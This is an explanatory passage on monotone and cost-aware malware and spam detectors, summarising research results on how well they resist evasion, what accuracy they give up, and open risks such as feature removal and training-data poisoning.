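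Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus service. In late 2018 it deployed monotone logistic regression models, which are glass-box models if their features are readable. They detect less malware overall than the ordinary classifiers, so Microsoft runs them alongside those classifiers and combines the results. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that no other classifier blocked. That figure doesn't measure how many false alarms the model added.

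### When adding content lowers a feature

A monotone model gives no guarantee if adding content to a file can lower its feature values. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of byte histograms, which record each byte value's share of a file. Adding other bytes lowers that share but not the raw count.

The paper's first proposition is the argument above, stated for whatever changes the attacker is permitted to make. The second is a converse, that any detector that resists all permitted changes can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably processed features. For example, the detector's own yes-or-no decision can serve as the only processed feature. No permitted change can turn a yes into a no, and a model that repeats the feature is monotone.

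The converse means that choosing a monotone model doesn't rule out any robust detector, provided the engineer can find the right features. Those features may not be readable, however. For example, a neural network's decision would be a valid feature, but an analyst would learn nothing from that feature's curve.

Gimenez and colleagues tested detectors on Windows programs. For each detector, they ran eight query-only attacks on 200 malicious files that it had correctly flagged. A file counted as resistant if all eight attacks, each limited to one minute, failed.

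| Features | Boosted trees: AUC | Boosted trees: resistant | Monotone trees: AUC | Monotone trees: resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, several thousand | 0.975 | 75.0% | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by experts | 0.923 | 99.0% | 0.762 | 100% |
| EMBER, only those that attacks had not lowered | 0.938 | 100% | 0.867 | 100% |

With the full EMBER features, making the trees monotone reduced the AUC without improving resistance. Resistance differed by only three files, which could easily be due to chance.

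Choosing better features made a much bigger difference than making the model monotone. The researchers examined 1,033 altered files and kept only the features whose values had never fallen. Even ordinary boosted trees then resisted every attack, and they lost less AUC than monotone trees. But the evidence for the ordinary trees is a test in which the attacks failed on all 200 files. The true success rate of the same attacks could still be about 1.5%, and a different attack might do better. There is a proof that the monotone trees resist evasion, but it assumes that the remaining features never fall, even under attacks the researchers didn't try.

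Gimenez and colleagues also designed a neural network, *ERDALT*, that learns combinations of features that known attacks can't lower. Suppose an attacker can replace a call to one Windows function, CreateFile, with a call to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. The first count falls by one and the second rises by one, but their sum stays the same. *ERDALT* learns a linear layer *L* for which *L*(δ) ≥ 0 for every known change δ to the features. After *n* changes,

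*L*(*x* + δ₁ + … + δₙ) = *L*(*x*) + *L*(δ₁) + … + *L*(δₙ) ≥ *L*(*x*),

so a monotone model that takes *L*'s outputs as its features can't give a lower score. The third proposition states that this guarantee holds if the training data include every possible change. In practice they didn't, and *ERDALT* resisted attacks on 96% of files, with an AUC of 0.930.

A learned mixture of thousands of features is hard to read, but an engineer can create simple sums of features by hand and use them as inputs to an EBM. For example, a feature called "files created by either function" is as readable as the two features it replaces.

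### Thirty months of Android malware

Herzog and colleagues measured the downsides of monotone detection on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, dated between 2021 and 2024. They trained each detector on the first year and reported results for the last 30 months. Each month they updated the detector with correct labels for the 400 apps whose classifications were least certain. About 10% of the test apps were malicious.

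The features are text strings found in an app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. *DREBIN*, a detector from 2014, gives each string a weight and adds up the weights of the strings present, so it is a GAM. *SEC-SVM* is a similar linear detector that limits the size of each weight, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The researchers used 10,000 strings with both detectors.

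The strongest attacker in the tests knew the whole model and could add up to 100 pieces of code taken from benign apps. The table shows each detector's F1 score without an attack, the attack success rate, and the F1 score when the attacker altered malicious apps throughout and those apps also entered the monthly updates.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Attack success rate | F1, attacked and updated |
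|---|---|---|---|
| *DREBIN* | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| *SEC-SVM* | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 |
| *DREBIN* with non-negative weights | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 |
| LightGBM | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| *MalSets* without the monotone restriction | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
| *MalSets* | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

Limiting the size of the weights, as *SEC-SVM* does, didn't stop this attacker, but requiring every weight to be zero or more did, because then no added string could lower the score. Less capable attackers also often succeeded against detectors that were not monotone. Attackers who knew neither the features nor the model, and just added random pieces of code, succeeded 62% of the time on average.

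Without the monotonicity restriction, LightGBM's F1 score was 7.6 points higher than *DREBIN*'s. Among the monotone versions, the black-box trees were only 0.3 points ahead of the readable linear model. In this test, an organisation that required protection against additions would have lost almost no F1 by also requiring a glass box. The trees' lead might be larger with more features, since expanding the vocabulary to 100,000 strings raised F1 by 3.5 to 4.3 points for every monotone detector except the linear one.

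*MalSets*, the researchers' own detector, performed much better than either. A text encoder converts each string into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns that list into 200 values. For each position, *MalSets* keeps the highest value from any string in the app. It then multiplies these maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up. Adding a string to the app can raise a maximum but never lower it, so it can't lower the total.

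Only part of the computation in *MalSets* is readable, so it is not a glass box. An analyst could see which string produced each maximum and how much that maximum added to the score, but not why the network gave the string a high value.

It scores higher partly because it can use strings that weren't in its training data. Of the distinct strings in the test period, 85% didn't occur in the training year, so a detector with a fixed vocabulary can't use them. An EBM with one term per string would have the same weakness.

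The results are limited because the researchers calculated how each piece of code would change an app's features instead of rebuilding and running every altered app. They chose the 100-piece maximum as a stress test, so real attackers may succeed less often. All the apps also came from a single store.

### Why monotone models lose accuracy

A monotone model never lowers an input's maliciousness score because of something an attacker could add. If a benign app has all the features of a malicious one plus several harmless ones, the model must score the benign app at least as high, so it can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware with the vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% when the detector uses every string. More detailed features therefore make the problem less common, but a model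 with 100,000 terms is too large for anyone to read in full.

Making a detector hard to evade can involve very little trade-off when a few of its features already consistently indicate either malicious or benign activity. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, tested detectors that used 15 features to identify Twitter spam accounts. They required the score to rise with four of the features, such as the share of tweets containing links, and to fall with two others, the account's age and its number of followers.

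| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotone XGBoost | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Monotone linear model | 70.1% | 2.4% |

These models can still use benign evidence, because the restriction fixes only whether an increase in each of the six features raises or lowers the suspicion score. Having many followers lowers the score, but followers cost money. To check this, the researchers analysed 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers sold for more.

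The linear model did much worse than the monotone trees, either because it could fit only straight-line effects or because it missed interactions. A monotone EBM can fit curves and some interactions, so it might recover much of the difference, but none of these studies tested one. On another dataset, which covered websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, monotone XGBoost detected 99.8% of malicious sites, compared with 100% for ordinary XGBoost.

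### Guarantees beyond monotonicity

Monotone detectors are one example of a global guarantee, which holds for every possible input. The certificates described earlier for additive models cover one input at a time, so they don't help with attacks that look unlike the test data. Chen and colleagues define several other global properties, two of which are easy to check in a GAM without pair terms:

- Stability: changing a given feature to any value never moves the score by more than a constant *c*. A GAM has this property if the highest and lowest points of the feature's curve are no more than *c* apart.
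- High confidence: if the malicious probability is at least 0.98, changing one cheap feature can't prevent an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. A probability of 0.98 is a score of 3.9, so it is enough that no cheap feature's curve has a range greater than 3.9.

In the phishing example, the domain-age curve runs from at least +3.4 down to −0.8, a range of at least 4.2. If phishers could easily obtain older domains, that range would be too large for the high-confidence guarantee. Capping the curve at +3.0 would reduce the range to 3.8. The cap would weaken the evidence from very new domains, but features that attackers can easily change could still influence borderline decisions. Dropping those features would lose their information entirely.

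Black-box ensembles need a more elaborate method. Chen and colleagues use boosting to add a tree, then convert the model into logical rules. A solver searches for two inputs that violate a required property. If it finds a pair, the training algorithm adjusts the rules to remove that violation. These two steps repeat until the solver proves that no violations exist.

On the spam accounts, enforcing five properties together lowered recall by 5.4 percentage points compared with ordinary XGBoost and raised the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points. On the mining websites, enforcing four properties kept recall at 100% but raised the false positive rate from 0.3% to 3.2%. The spam-account models took a median of 29 hours to train, compared with about a minute for an ordinary XGBoost model.

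Other guarantees apply to particular file formats. Herzog and colleagues cite a PDF detector with a verified guarantee that inserting pages from benign documents cannot help an attacker.

### Making evasion more expensive

Defenders can also try to make evasion harder without ruling it out. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* rates how hard or expensive it is for an attacker to raise or lower each feature. For Twitter spam links, adding hashtags is easy, while moving servers closer together is expensive and often beyond the spammer's control. When the training algorithm considers a split, it assumes that attackers will push examples across the threshold wherever the change is easy enough, so it favours splits that still separate the classes after such changes.

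The researchers compared ordinary boosted trees with 19 models trained under different assumptions about cost. They measured the cheapest successful evasion with an exact solver, using the same weighted costs for the three models here:

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Cost of evasion, relative to ordinary trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | 99.38% | 0.89% | 1 |
| Mild cost-aware training | 98.24% | 2.05% | about 10 |
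| Stronger cost-aware training | 96.54% | 4.09% | 10.6 |

The stronger model gives the paper's headline result, but the milder one is almost as hard to evade and raises half as many false alarms. On the 71,070 benign links in the test set, the ordinary trees would raise about 630 false alarms, the milder model 1,460 and the stronger one 2,910. Training against still larger changes didn't reliably make the model harder to evade.

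The cost is a weighted total of changes to features, not money, so nobody knows whether a tenfold increase would deter a spammer. The robust models were also harder to read, with 150 trees up to 24 tests deep, compared with 30 trees up to 8 deep for the ordinary model. The same training idea could apply to an EBM's small trees, but the paper includes no test of this.

### What monotone detectors leave open

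Attackers can still try to remove malicious features. Incer and colleagues argue that this is harder than adding benign ones because it may break the malware, but they don't claim it is impossible. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible but don't test them. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program, can hide features from a detector that doesn't run the file.

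Removal is especially easy in phishing, because a phisher can write a new message without the suspicious words. A monotone model of word counts would therefore offer little protection. Address length and the number of links are also unsafe, because a phisher can raise or lower either one. If the engineer deleted both terms from the example EBM, the email that scored 1.2 would score 0.1, barely above the threshold of 0. The phisher could no longer avoid the alarm by changing either feature, but the model would miss other phishing emails that it had caught only because of those terms.

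The assumptions about which changes are difficult can also be wrong. Incer and colleagues treated a trusted signature as nearly impossible for malware to obtain, and they limited this feature to well-known signers with no malicious programs in the training data. Microsoft reports that criminals have impersonated legitimate businesses to get trusted certificates, and that the LockerGoga ransomware carried one. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates, which protects against this trick but gives up useful evidence about benign software.

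Software errors can weaken a guarantee too. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a linear malware detector that attackers could always evade by adding its 41 most benign features. Non-negative weights stopped this attack completely. For a neural network that reads raw bytes, the same restriction reduced evasion to 0.6% of files, although in theory it should have been zero. Such a gap can come from any step of the software, so engineers still need to test the finished detector by attacking it.

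A monotone detector can also miss malware that nobody has altered to evade it. In Incer and colleagues' tests, the monotone detector trained in February 2014 had a recall of 57% on the next batch of files but 33% on files from June. Its false positive rate also fell, from 1.0% to 0.6%, so part of the drop in recall may reflect a stricter effective threshold. Regular retraining can help the detector keep up, but it gives attackers another opportunity to attack it.

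That opportunity is poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could add malicious features to benign apps and get those apps into the training set. The model would then learn to give those features less weight, and malware with the same features might go undetected. The monotone restriction doesn't prevent this, because a flat curve never slopes downwards. With an EBM, an engineer could compare each curve before and after retraining and investigate any that had suddenly flattened, although a slow change spread over many updates would be harder to notice.
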